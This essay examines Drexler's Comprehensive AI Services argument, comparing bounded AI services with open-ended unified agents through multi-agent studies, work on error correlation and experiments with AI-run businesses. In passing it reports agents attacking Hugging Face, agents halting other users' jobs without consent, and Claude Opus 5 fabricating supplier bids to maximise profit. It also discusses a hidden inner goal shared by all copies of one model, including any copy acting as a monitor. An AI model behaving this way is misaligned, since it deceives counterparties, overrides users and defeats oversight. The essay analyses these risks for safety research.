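These results count against a simple version of Drexler's case for dividing up work. Each programmer had a clear, bounded job, but none of those jobs covered patient safety. Still, a team behaving worse isn't evidence that it has formed an open-ended goal of its own. The researchers gave the agents a shared, bounded goal, and the teams failed because too few of the agents took responsibility for it. The study covers only Claude models, and another Claude model judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts.

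The remedy is also awkwardly similar to Ngo's overseer, since it gives one agent a view of the whole system and authority over all its parts. In the experiment, that authority covered one small program and ended with the project. A safety lead for a company's entire operations would have a much broader job with no obvious end.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that work for different people and have no built-in common goal. They created 77 scenarios in which users competed for something limited, such as computing tokens, clinic appointments or a place in a queue of software changes. They compared a single coordinating agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The teams did worse in all four settings.

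The difference was large when researchers' agents shared a token budget. The coordinators achieved 64% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5. Teams that could exchange messages achieved 30% and 12%, and teams that couldn't communicate achieved 7% and 2%. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

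Agents running on GPT and Qwen models also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Each agent was trying to finish its own user's work with a limited budget, though an observer might see a struggle for power. Episodes with such interference usually had better overall results than other episodes of the same scenario, but the users whose jobs were stopped may have been unhappy.

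Some failures happened simply because an agent acted before reading its messages. In group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the request, but in roughly a third to a half of cases it placed the order before the message was in its context. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with a rule that an agent had to read its messages before checking out. The request was then honoured in 73% of the Opus 5 reruns, up from 46% without the rule, and in 62% of the Sonnet 5 reruns, up from 30%.

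This study supports Drexler's claim that a system of agents need not act as one agent. But the lack of cooperation that he calls a feature left many users with worse results.

Agents can behave alike without cooperating because they have read the same information, and this may look like a common plan. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents chose between two services, one that could complete six jobs and one that could complete two. If all nine chose the larger service, only six jobs would get done and the smaller service would go unused. In all five models tested, groups of agents that saw the same record of past successes left capacity unused. Giving the agents different random numbers reduced the loss.

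The agents that attacked Hugging Face are better evidence that a group can take up a common project, because they assigned work to one another. In the experiments, the researchers could correct most failures with a lead agent, clearer instructions or a change to the software. Paliskara and colleagues caution that systems that arise on their own may not have a lead agent, as when different people's agents meet in a shared workspace and nobody can appoint one.

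## Is one general model that performs every service a unified agent?

All the agents in each Claude team ran on the same model. Using one model for many jobs is now common, because a language model can translate a contract for one customer, debug a program for another and draft a lesson plan for a third. In his 2019 report, Drexler expected separate systems to do such jobs. A single model that does all of them may look like the unified agent he was arguing against.

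"Unified" can mean two things here. A system has unified capabilities if one set of weights, the adjustable numbers in its network, does many kinds of work. It has a unified purpose if one persistent goal directs that work. Drexler tends to argue against both together, since his unified agent holds general capabilities and also pursues goals in the world at large. But his safety objection is to the purpose. A general model isn't a unified agent unless it also has such a goal, and an agent with such a goal doesn't need to hold all its capabilities in one model:

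| | Separate bounded tasks | One persistent, open-ended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Many specialised models | Drexler's 2019 picture of AI services | A simple controller that uses specialists to make as much money as possible |
| One general model | A language model that does unrelated jobs for different customers | The unified agent as people usually imagine it |

Shah made a similar distinction in 2019, after exchanging emails with Drexler. He asked whether AI systems would be modular or well integrated and, separately, whether integrated systems would pursue long-term goals. He and Drexler disagreed about integration, but he wasn't sure they disagreed much about goals. He found it plausible that even an opaque, well-integrated system would lack the classic dangers of a unified agent.

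### The 2019 dispute over modular systems

Drexler doubted that developers could sensibly train one system to do everything. End-to-end training needs a measure of success, and he asked what that measure would be for a system meant to hold conversations, guide vehicles and do AI research. At the time, researchers had trouble getting AI systems to transfer skills even between similar games.

Drexler expected broad ability to come from combining focused parts, as it does in human organisations. A chemical company needs organic chemists, mechanical engineers, financial managers and people who deal with customers, and they can train separately because their subjects have little in common. A focused part can also add knowledge that a system wouldn't learn from a single task. For example, children rarely chase balls into the road, so a system trained only on driving might respond badly when one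 does. A component that models human behaviour could learn how children chase balls from playgrounds.

Separate services needn't look separate to the customer. In one scheme that Drexler describes, every service s has a position v(s) in an abstract space where similar services are close together. The system gives each new task t a position too, and sends it to the nearest service:

s* = argmin ‖v(t) − v(s)‖.

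If no existing service is close enough to the task, the system sends the task to a service that develops new ones. Someone typing requests into such a system might not be able to tell it from a single general model.

Drexler also argued that an integrated agent seems simpler than a collection of services because people leave its mechanism undescribed, which gives them "only the illusion of simplicity". An agent that improves itself has to do everything an automated AI laboratory does, and an agent with many abilities needs some way to coordinate them. Whatever coordinates them could presumably connect separate services as well. This is a good reason not to assume that a unified agent is the simpler option, but it doesn't show that separate services are easier to build, because training might produce the coordinating mechanism without anyone designing it.

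Two of Drexler's own examples suggest that training can do this. Google had trained one network to translate 12 language pairs using no more parameters than its model for a single pair, with results "reasonably close" to those of the best single-pair models. Another Google translation model contained thousands of small networks, called experts, and a managing component that passed each sentence fragment to a few of them. The experts specialised during training, although nobody had assigned them subjects. Drexler took this as evidence that division of labour is natural even in a task that seems indivisible. But the experts were parts of one model, not separate products that developers could test and reuse.

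Shah argued that for any particular task, an integrated system, which is opaque and unstructured, will eventually outperform a modular one if it has enough data, computing power and model capacity. He pointed to computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end training had already overtaken more structured methods. He accepted that modular systems would usually come first, because they need fewer resources, and that they would work better in situations unlike those in training. Two years later he added that harder tasks require more resources before integrated systems do better. At any given time, people would therefore use modular systems for the most complex tasks. As resources grew, they would replace these with integrated systems and build new modular ones for still harder tasks. He expected this to continue until AI was somewhat beyond human level.

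Ngo doubted that many complex tasks could be divided. He gave the example of writing his critique of Drexler. As he wrote, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which drew on conversations, essays and broad background knowledge, and which kept changing. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* he accepted that an advanced system might have modules, but thought that requiring humans to be able to specify or even understand them would make the system uncompetitive.

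Ngo added that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need similar faculties, he argued, merging them would be more efficient, and it would be better still if the merged system could learn new tasks as quickly as people do. He concluded that such a system would be "the same sort of AGI that we're usually worried about" rather than a service.

That conclusion goes too far, because merging the faculties needed for translation and programming doesn't create a goal that outlasts either job. Ngo had other reasons to expect open-ended goals. Humans pursue them, and many researchers hoped to reach general AI by training agents in simulated worlds. Those reasons concern how developers train a system and would apply to a modular one too.

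Integration can make a system harder to control even if the system has no dangerous goal. Developers can test a separate vision component on its own or limit the information it receives. In the discussion of Shah's summary, one reader imagined a language service that supplies a text classifier, a keyboard corrector and a translator, and learns from the errors of all three. Shah agreed that such halfway cases were possible, but expected the information passing between the services to become harder for people to interpret. He also expected developers to find it harder to say what any one service didn't know.

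Part of the dispute was about how much different tasks have in common. Drexler expected few direct links between subjects such as celestial mechanics and ancient Greek because of the nature of the subjects. Shah suspected that the gaps reflected the limits of human minds. Another reader proposed connecting a network that plays Super Mario to one that translates Greek, training them together, and seeing whether the connections grow strong. Developers soon tried something similar on a far larger scale by training single networks on text about almost every subject.

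### What language models changed

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, argued that Drexler's report had neglected foundation models. These are large networks that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, often by fine-tuning, which is a little more training on examples of one task. Barnett got the impression from the report that developers would train a new model from scratch for every job in the economy, though he allowed that Drexler might not have meant this. He thought training a separate model for each job would be extremely wasteful once a single training run became very expensive.

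He gave a made-up example. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion plus $1 billion for each task it is adapted to. The total costs for n tasks, in billions of dollars, are

separate models: 1,000n

one general model: 999 + n.

For a single task, a separate model and a general model cost the same. For 100 tasks, separate models cost $100 trillion and the general model costs about $1.1 trillion. Automation would also arrive much more suddenly with the general model, because whoever paid for it could then cheaply adapt it to almost anything.

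Barnett still expected some specialisation, but for a different reason from Drexler's. Large general models are expensive to run, so a company that needs only translations would compress its model as much as it could while keeping the translations good enough. An AI chief executive might need to be so general that compressing it would be a mistake. Barnett didn't think the core of Drexler's framework was necessarily wrong, and credited him with predicting millions of AI systems instead of one huge one.

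Drexler conceded much of this the same year, when he looked back at his report. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but language models turned out to provide many services with one general technology. They showed how a single system could have broad abilities, which "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut his argument about complexity. He also admitted that general agentic systems might be easier to achieve than he had thought.

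He replied that generality makes specialisation easier. Developers can turn a general model into a translator or a programming assistant by fine-tuning it, or simply by writing different instructions. A service then becomes one of many roles that the same model can play.

This reply works for the framework's definition of a service but not for its forecast of how developers would build services. The definition allows two services to share weights. But a model used in a narrow role keeps most of its unrelated abilities, so its behavior depends largely on its instructions and permissions, which are much easier to change than its weights.

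### Generality as a specialised role

By June 2025, Drexler was arguing that specialised models would return. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, an essay on his AI Prospects site, he predicted that large general models would increasingly coordinate smaller specialists, so that being a generalist would become a specialised role. He compared the general model to a computer's main processor, which passes work to other chips.

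His economic argument starts from the cost of training. Computing cost C grows with the number of parameters N multiplied by the amount of training text D. Since developers get the best results by increasing the text in proportion to the parameters,

C ∝ N · D and D ∝ N, so C ∝ N².

A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore takes a hundredth as much computation to train. The computation needed to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 models with 5 billion each. Together, the 10,000 small models would have 50 trillion parameters, 100 times as many as the large one, and each would take much less computation to run.

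But by the same formula, each small model would train on 1% as much text as the large model, so all 10,000 together would need 100 times as much. They could reuse general text, but then they would spend much of their capacity learning the same things. A field such as cardiology may not have enough text of its own to avoid this. Fine-tuning a general model needs far less text, but the resulting specialists are closely related.

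Drexler recognises that developing specialist models takes human work as well as computing. Someone has to decide where a specialist would help, collect its training data and judge its answers, and the people who know a field rarely know how to train models. Coordinating the specialists takes further work. He thinks these difficulties explain why companies kept enlarging general models, an approach he says "proved unexpectedly powerful". He expects AI assistance to reduce these difficulties.

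Drexler's best example is Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. His evidence for a wider shift in the industry is poor, because the main passage on it is an AI-written summary that he says he didn't verify and tells readers not to cite as fact.

The essay also describes a danger that depends little on how much one model can do. A model specialised in orchestration, Drexler writes, "could direct enormous AI resources while in itself having minimal capabilities". If instructed to make as much money as possible, it would have a unified purpose without unified capabilities. Drexler suggests limiting what an orchestrator knows and giving it selective access to outside resources, since it mainly has to ask good questions. This may be difficult, because he also expects orchestrators to be the large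 models that specialise in comprehension and high-level reasoning.

### Comparing general and specialised systems

Recent work on proteins gives some support to both Shah and Drexler. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general models that design proteins using reasoning and code. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small proteins intended to attach to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), 35 of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory (10.9%) attached to their targets, with at least one success for every target.

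For comparison, the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, reported a success rate of 19%. The two figures come from different experiments, so this comparison is only rough. MotifBench, a computer-based test of designing proteins around a given structural feature, allows a more direct one. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on this test, but a newer internal OpenAI model met the requirements with 43.7% of its designs, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion.

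Shah predicted roughly this order of events, with a specialised system leading at first and a general one overtaking it. In the laboratory, though, OpenAI got its results by combining a general model with specialised ones, much as Drexler recommends. The experiment offers no evidence of a unified purpose, because designing a protein that attaches to a target is a bounded task whether a general model or a specialised one does it.

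For language models, specialist training seems to help less. *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems* (2026) compared specialists with generalists of the same architecture and with generalists of similar performance, and found that the specialists typically did no better in their own fields. This comparison doesn't test Drexler's economic argument, which is about small specialists that are much cheaper than a large generalist.

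Other researchers have compared one agent with several agents that have different roles. The results are mixed, but roles help in some demanding work:

- *PublicAgent* (2025) studied a system of specialised agents for analysing public data. Stronger underlying models benefited as well as weaker ones. With the strongest model tested, the specialised agents won 97.5% of comparisons on average.
- *ST-Bench* (2026) used 492 questions about scientific data. GPT-5 alone scored 11.0 out of 100, and nine of ten multi-agent systems beat it, the best with 32.0. The gain came mainly from producing a usable answer more often. When the best systems did produce one, they met about the same share of targets as GPT-5.
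- *Specialists or Generalists* (2026) found no overall winner in essay grading. The specialists were better at spotting very weak essays, and the single agent did as well or better on average ones. The specialists needed four times as many calls to a model, but their grades were easier to audit because fixed rules combined them.

Dividing the work can also require a capable general model. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) compared single-agent and multi-agent versions of a treatment recommendation system. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the multi-agent version did worse in all six tests, and small models often struggled to create useful specialists and write clear instructions for them. With a 120-billion-parameter model, the multi-agent version did better in five tests and tied in the other. This fits Drexler's reply that generality makes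 specialisation easier.

However, the *PublicAgent* and epilepsy experiments each used one underlying model for all the specialist roles. The experiments are evidence for dividing up the work, which Drexler also favoured, but not for building a separate model for each job.

### What copies of one model share

Two copies of a model can pursue opposite goals. A language model chooses its next action a with a probability that can be written

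π_θ(a | g, h),

where θ stands for the weights, g for the instructions and h for everything else in the model's context. Copies share θ, but g and h can differ. One copy can bargain for a buyer while another bargains for the seller, and each will try to get a good price for its own client. Shared weights therefore don't give the copies a shared goal in the way that a shared instruction and a shared notes file did in the lamp shop.

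Copies do tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had groups of agents forecast the answers to 50 questions. The errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation ρ of 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

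n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten copies with a correlation of ρ = 0.68 are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than one agent alone, which got 70.2%.

Running most services on one general model weakens Drexler's case for having services check one another. He contrasted independent services with unified agents, which some people worried might share so much knowledge and reasoning that they would be effectively equivalent. The same worry applies to services that share a model. Drexler noted in 2023 that developers can diversify a model through further training or different prompts, but prompts don't change its weights.

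Buying models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Possible causes include overlapping training data and similar training methods. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also make similar mistakes, which is a problem when one model judges another's work.

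The forecasting correlations probably overstate the problem. The researchers measured each error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors under this measure, even if they had nothing else in common. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how one expects independent models to behave, and on which models and questions one includes.

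Systems that share errors can do harm without sharing a goal. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises earlier research in which systems built from the same pre-trained components tended to exclude the same individuals. If one company's software wrongly rejects an applicant, every other company that uses a related model could wrongly reject them too.

Copies may also share a disposition, a tendency that shows up across many tasks. One internal model was responsible for most of the activity in the attack on Hugging Face, so a shared disposition to help other agents could explain part of the attack, although the agents were also reading each other's messages. In ordinary work, a slight preference for one supplier might never affect whether a task succeeds, but thousands of copies acting on it could move a lot of business to that supplier without any plan.

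The more serious possibility is that training gives the model an open-ended inner goal. Every copy would then start with that goal, whatever its customer asked for, and the copies would not need notes or messages to share it. One general model could therefore have a unified purpose even though all its assigned tasks were bounded.

Whether sharing weights makes this more dangerous depends on which failure one fears. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each training run has a 1% chance of producing such a goal. With ten services on ten independently trained models, the chance that at least one has the goal is

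1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%,

while the chance that all ten have it is 0.01¹⁰, which is practically zero. With one model behind all ten services, both chances are 1%. A bad goal is less likely to appear at all, but if it does appear, it will also be in any service that monitors the others.

Fine-tuning separate versions might not remove the problem. Barnett warned that flaws in a foundation model could carry over to the models that developers derive from it. He thought this risk was partly offset because only a few companies can afford to train the best foundation models, which makes their development easier to control.

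## How strong is the claim that unified agents add little value beyond services?

Anyone with access to a capable agent can give it an open-ended goal, so it matters how much they would gain by doing so. In his 2019 report, Drexler answers this in Section 12, titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value". The claim is nearly impossible to dispute on one reading and quite easy to doubt on another.

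### The argument

Drexler was replying to a widespread belief that the pursuit of useful AI must end in unified agents. Some people thought that self-improving AI would almost unavoidably turn into such an agent, and he answered them with his account of automated research. Others thought that unified agents would be so valuable that nobody could resist building them. Section 12 is mainly a reply to this second group, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

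1. People value an AI system for what it does.
2. Anything useful that it does can be described as a service.
3. A collection that includes services for developing new services can supply any of them.
4. A unified agent therefore offers nothing useful that the collection couldn't also supply.
5. Unified agents are harder to build and riskier, so there is no compelling practical reason to build them.

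Drexler's examples of what people want from AI include driving a car, caring for a patient, proving a theorem and disarming an opponent. He accepts that scientific curiosity will lead some people to build unified agents. But he thinks that military and economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare are more powerful motives, and that none of them in itself calls for such agents.

The argument has a gap between its last two steps, because a collection of services may be able to do everything a unified agent can, but more slowly or at a higher price. Drexler writes that what matters in practice is the scope, quality and reliability of services, along with the time, cost and human effort needed to acquire them.

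The argument also deals more with self-modification than with goals. Drexler writes in the opening summary of Section 12 that there is no compelling motivation to build "self-modifying AGI agents", and elsewhere finds it hard to see what "autonomous open-ended self-transformation" would add. Development services are a good substitute for self-modification, because developers can get a new ability by ordering a new system, but not for an open-ended goal. The money-maximiser that Drexler warns about could run on a fixed network, so it might be valuable to its owner even if self-modification were worthless.

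### How much does Drexler claim?

Drexler words the conclusion differently in different parts of the report, and some versions are much easier to refute than others:

| Drexler's wording | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Unified agents offer "no unique and substantial value" in providing general AI services | One large benefit that only a unified agent can provide |
| They offer "no compelling value" | A benefit large enough to outweigh the extra difficulty and risk |
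| The incentives to build them appear "remarkably small" | Strong practical reasons for people to build them |
| They have "relatively low marginal instrumental value" | A large gain over what services already provide |

The last wording is the most careful. Drexler's "marginal" limits the claim to the value a unified agent would add in a world that already has services, and "instrumental" excludes its value to people who want one for its own sake. Most of the disagreement is about a condition he adds in his discussion of cancer research, where he writes that the advantages of risky unified agents are "questionable" if other systems can supply the full range of advanced abilities "efficiently".

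These wordings can be read as three different claims. One is true by definition, one compares the performance of services and unified agents, and one is a forecast that few people will want to build unified agents.

### True by definition

Drexler intended "comprehensive" in CAIS to cover as much as "general" in AGI. Comprehensive services include coordinating all the other services and presenting them to the user as one seamless system. Drexler thinks anyone who proposes that a unified agent could provide services beyond these has either misunderstood the model or rejected it, perhaps because they don't believe it is feasible.

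Understood this way, no example could refute the claim, because anything useful that a critic says a unified agent could do is added to the list of services. But this also makes the claim uninformative. A company can't use it to judge whether a unified agent would be cheaper than the services it now buys, nor can a government use it to predict how many people will want one.

Accepting agents as services makes the definitional claim even stronger. Drexler's framework includes agents that can spend a day repairing a large program, so a critic can't object that services are only tools like translators and can't do such jobs. However, including agents also narrows the contrast that made the claim interesting. Many readers in 2019 took Drexler to be comparing a set of tools with a machine that plans and acts. If services include capable agents, the remaining difference is that their tasks end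 and a unified agent's don't. In 2023, Drexler expected the most versatile services to evolve into "functional equivalents of aligned, general agents", but thought they would differ from unified agents in how people build, monitor and correct them, and in having more limited goals.

Readers may also confuse two senses of "service". The definitional argument relies on the broad sense, in which any task done for a client counts. Drexler's case for safety relies on the narrow sense, in which services are bounded and may leave out something that people want. Confusing the two could lead a reader to conclude that bounded services can do everything useful, which neither definition shows.

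### Bounded services compared with unified agents

The claim becomes substantive when services must be bounded and still match a unified agent on cost, speed and quality. Drexler says they can. He writes in a heading of his report that the services model works "without sacrificing efficiency or generality", and he told Shah in an email that he was persuaded it was wrong to expect unified agents to be more integrated, flexible or efficient.

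Some of Drexler's reasons concern quality. Developers can test a component for vision or motion planning thoroughly and reuse it in many products. They can also ask for several competing designs, send them to independent reviewers, and have a separate team try to break the result. The extra work is worth paying for on a spacecraft but not on a restaurant booking, since three competing designs cost about three times as much as one.

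Shah disagreed with Drexler in 2019, remarking that "unified agents seem to work better". Ngo went further in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, predicting that unified agents would eventually overtake collections of services. He expected them to have a more efficient internal structure and to work harder at improving themselves.

The evidence on general and specialised systems is mixed, and much of it doesn't concern open-ended goals. The framework counts a general model with a bounded task as a service, so services can also have any advantage that comes from integration. Ngo's point about self-improvement does concern open-ended goals, because an agent with a bounded task has less reason to keep improving itself. Drexler would answer that development services can make the improvements instead.

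It is clearer that unified agents have become easier to build. In 2019, Drexler thought they would require conceptual breakthroughs, whereas services would grow out of ordinary research and development. A unified agent would then have had to offer a great deal to be worth building. By 2023, he thought language models had made general agentic systems "more directly accessible" than he had expected. If the extra work is mainly writing a different instruction and granting wider permissions, even a small expected gain may tempt someone to build one.

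### What could an open-ended agent add?

The comparison can be written as a difference:

Δ = V(open-ended agent) − V(best bundle of services).

Drexler claims that, after all costs, a unified agent would be worth little more to its owner than a bundle of services, or even less. The bundle may include highly capable agents, provided their tasks are bounded.

An open-ended agent could be worth more because it needs less supervision. Its owner might not have to specify tasks, or even know which tasks are worth doing. It might also need fewer handovers, which take time and can lose information.

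An invented example illustrates how these savings might add up. A small online business uses services that need an hour of the owner's time each day, which the owner values at $50.

| | Supervised services | Open-ended agent |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings before costs | $200 | $200 |
| Computing | $30 | $30 |
| Owner's time | $50 | $0 |
| Cost of mistakes | $10 | L |
| Net value | $110 | $170 − L |

The open-ended agent is worth more if its mistakes cost less than $60 a day. If they cost $100, the supervised business is better, at $110 a day against $70. But supervision limits how many businesses one person can run, so leaving them unsupervised could be attractive even if each one earned less. With eight hours a day, the owner can supervise eight businesses and gain $880. A hundred unsupervised businesses that each net $70 would bring in $7,000, if that many could be found.

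This argument against Drexler weakens once the table includes a bounded agent that works alone for long periods. Suppose the owner lets such an agent run the business for a month at a time, with a spending limit and a list of permitted activities, and spends one hour at the end of each month checking the results and renewing its task. That hour costs about $1.67 a day. If the agent's mistakes are as costly as the open-ended agent's, the business is worth about $168 − L a day, nearly as much as with no supervision. Most of the open-ended agent's apparent value came from letting it work alone for a long time, which a bounded agent can also do.

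The owner has to actually review the task each month, because renewing it without reading anything recreates the lamp shop's endless loop.

Services can also reduce unified agents' other advantages. Someone who doesn't know what to ask for can request a list of ten businesses worth starting, which is a bounded task, and choose from it. One agent can do a whole job without handing it to another service, and stop when the job is done.

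Waiting for human approval is a greater disadvantage where speed is vital. If an agent takes one minute to make a decision and a person takes an hour to approve it, an equally fast agent that needs no approval can make 61 decisions in the same time. A reader of Drexler's 2023 post thought unified agents would have a decisive advantage in a military or cyber conflict because they could react faster and keep the whole situation in a single context. The reader wanted trustworthy unified agents to guard against hostile ones.

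Drexler considered this pressure in 2019. He accepts direct AI control of fast tactical actions, but argues that a strategy can include quick responses that people have approved in advance. His example is American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades but which still provides for a swift counterstrike. He thinks events that demand an unplanned change of strategy at superhuman speed will be rare, and that people could approve strategies that allow great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. This works for events that planners foresee, but the more flexibility they allow for unforeseen events, the closer they come to handing strategy over to the AI.

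After these adjustments, an open-ended agent still has two possible advantages over a bounded agent that works alone for long periods. It never needs its task renewed, which saves very little, and it may use means the owner wouldn't have thought to permit. Some of these could be harmless and profitable, such as entering a market the owner had never heard of, while others could be profitable because they cheat someone.

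### An agent that makes money for its owner

The best counterexample to Drexler's claim came from a reader's comment on his 2023 post. The reader argued that an agent would have enormous value if its owner could give it the open-ended task of earning money, with little or no supervision. According to the comment, services can perform all the same functions for the productive economy, but not for an individual who simply wants a larger bank balance. The reader linked this to rent-seeking, or gaining income without producing anything of value.

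*The Capitalist Agent*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a similar system. It predicts an agent that can run a business "from front to back", contacting customers by itself, in order to put money in its operator's bank account.

The counterexample relies on the difference between private value and value to society. Suppose an agent notices that a shop has mistakenly priced a $150 lamp at $50 and buys it before anyone else does. The agent's owner is $100 better off and the shop is $100 worse off, so society has gained nothing. If "compelling value" means value to society, the example doesn't refute Drexler. If it means a reason for someone to build the agent, the owner's $100 gain qualifies, and whole businesses might run on such opportunities.

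Services can help an individual get rich, contrary to the comment's suggestion. A person can use a bounded trading program, a bounded marketing agent and a service that suggests business ideas. The question is how much more an unsupervised agent would earn after subtracting the losses from its mistakes, which is Δ again.

Profit is also a practical goal for AI because anyone can measure it. In *Book Review* (2019), a review of Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander relays a worry that AI services will naturally be better at objective aims, such as maximising a company's profits, than at vague ones, such as acting responsibly towards society. If so, agents that make money for their owners may become effective sooner than agents that serve everyone else's interests. The review presents this as a problem for AI services, so it could arise without any unified agent.

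### Experiments with AI-run businesses

Since 2025, several experiments have put AI models in charge of a business and told them to make a profit. These experiments test whether a model can make money with little supervision, which is what the counterexample requires.

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated and real businesses, had a version of Claude, which they called Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions, which included "Your task is to generate profits". Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that Claudius lost money over time in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost.

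The second phase went better. Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Customers paid more and waited longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

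Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and whose approval was required for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it denied them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspected that the business made money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. A separate agent that only designed and ordered merchandise was more successful, which Anthropic attributed partly to the clear division of roles.

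This fits Drexler's view of how to organise AI work fairly well, but it is poor evidence that a shop can run without people. Humans stocked the shelves and delivered the goods. Claudius had no access to a payment system, so it had to check with a person before buying anything. Staff also had to stop the agents from making bad decisions. Claudius and Cash were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law forbids such contracts. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

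When *Wall Street Journal* reporters took over a similar kiosk, they set out to exploit it. According to Futurism, the AI started with $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish before it went broke. Real shops also have customers who cheat, but few face a large group of people trying to bankrupt them.

Models do much better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. The simulation includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average balance of $15,514.70 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,936.76.

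Opus 5 made some of that money dishonestly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model fabricated supplier bids. Its instructions were to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its balance after a year of operation. An owner who wanted only a larger balance might count the fabrication as part of the agent's value, though the suppliers would see it as a loss. TechRepublic cautions that a simulation doesn't prove the model would behave the same way in a live business.

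Andon Labs also leased a café in Stockholm and gave an AI agent named Mona a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gives a favourable account of the first two weeks, although a café run by an AI may attract curious customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), by contrast, describes a shop that had no customers and was losing money fast.

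The closest test of the counterexample is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the first results, which Andon Labs published on 5 December. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, email and the ability to create further agents. The rules banned human help and unsolicited sales messages, and required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

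All 15 businesses lost money, so a model that spent nothing would have beaten every entrant. Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, and Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, although it spent only $65 per business on advertising and sold nothing.

This result contrasts sharply with the simulation, but 77 hours is very little time for a new business, and many profitable companies lose money in their first week. In the simulated test, the leading model has a year to build up its balance and doesn't have to invent a product that people want.

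None of these experiments measures Δ directly, because none compares an unsupervised agent with the best supervised services in the same business. They also impose limits that a true money-maximiser wouldn't have. *Make Me a Million-Bench* sets an end time, a starting budget and rules about how to treat customers, and *Vending-Bench 2* ends after one simulated year. The results so far give Drexler some support, because they suggest that leaving current models alone with a real business costs more in mistakes than it saves in supervision. As models improve, their mistakes will probably become less costly, which would make both open-ended agents and bounded agents with long tasks more attractive.

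### Will people build them anyway?

The claim is weakest as a forecast that few people will want to build unified agents. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo summarizes Drexler as saying that there won't be much demand for unified AIs that carry out large tasks by themselves, because systems of services will do those tasks just as well or better.

Drexler's own expectations conflict with such a forecast. In the section where he calls the incentives weak, he writes that people will probably build unified agents unless someone prevents it, given the "widespread desire to realize the dream of AGI". When he revisited Section 12 in 2023, he said that services had reduced the value of such agents but that the development of unified agents still "seems likely".

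These statements don't contradict each other, because weak incentives can still produce a likely outcome when many people have the opportunity. Suppose that 1,000 groups are able to build a unified agent, and that each has only a 0.1% chance of doing so in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Even if almost every group decided against building a unified agent, there would probably be one within a year or two. Weak incentives to build them would still help, since a world with one or two such agents is easier to defend than a world with thousands.

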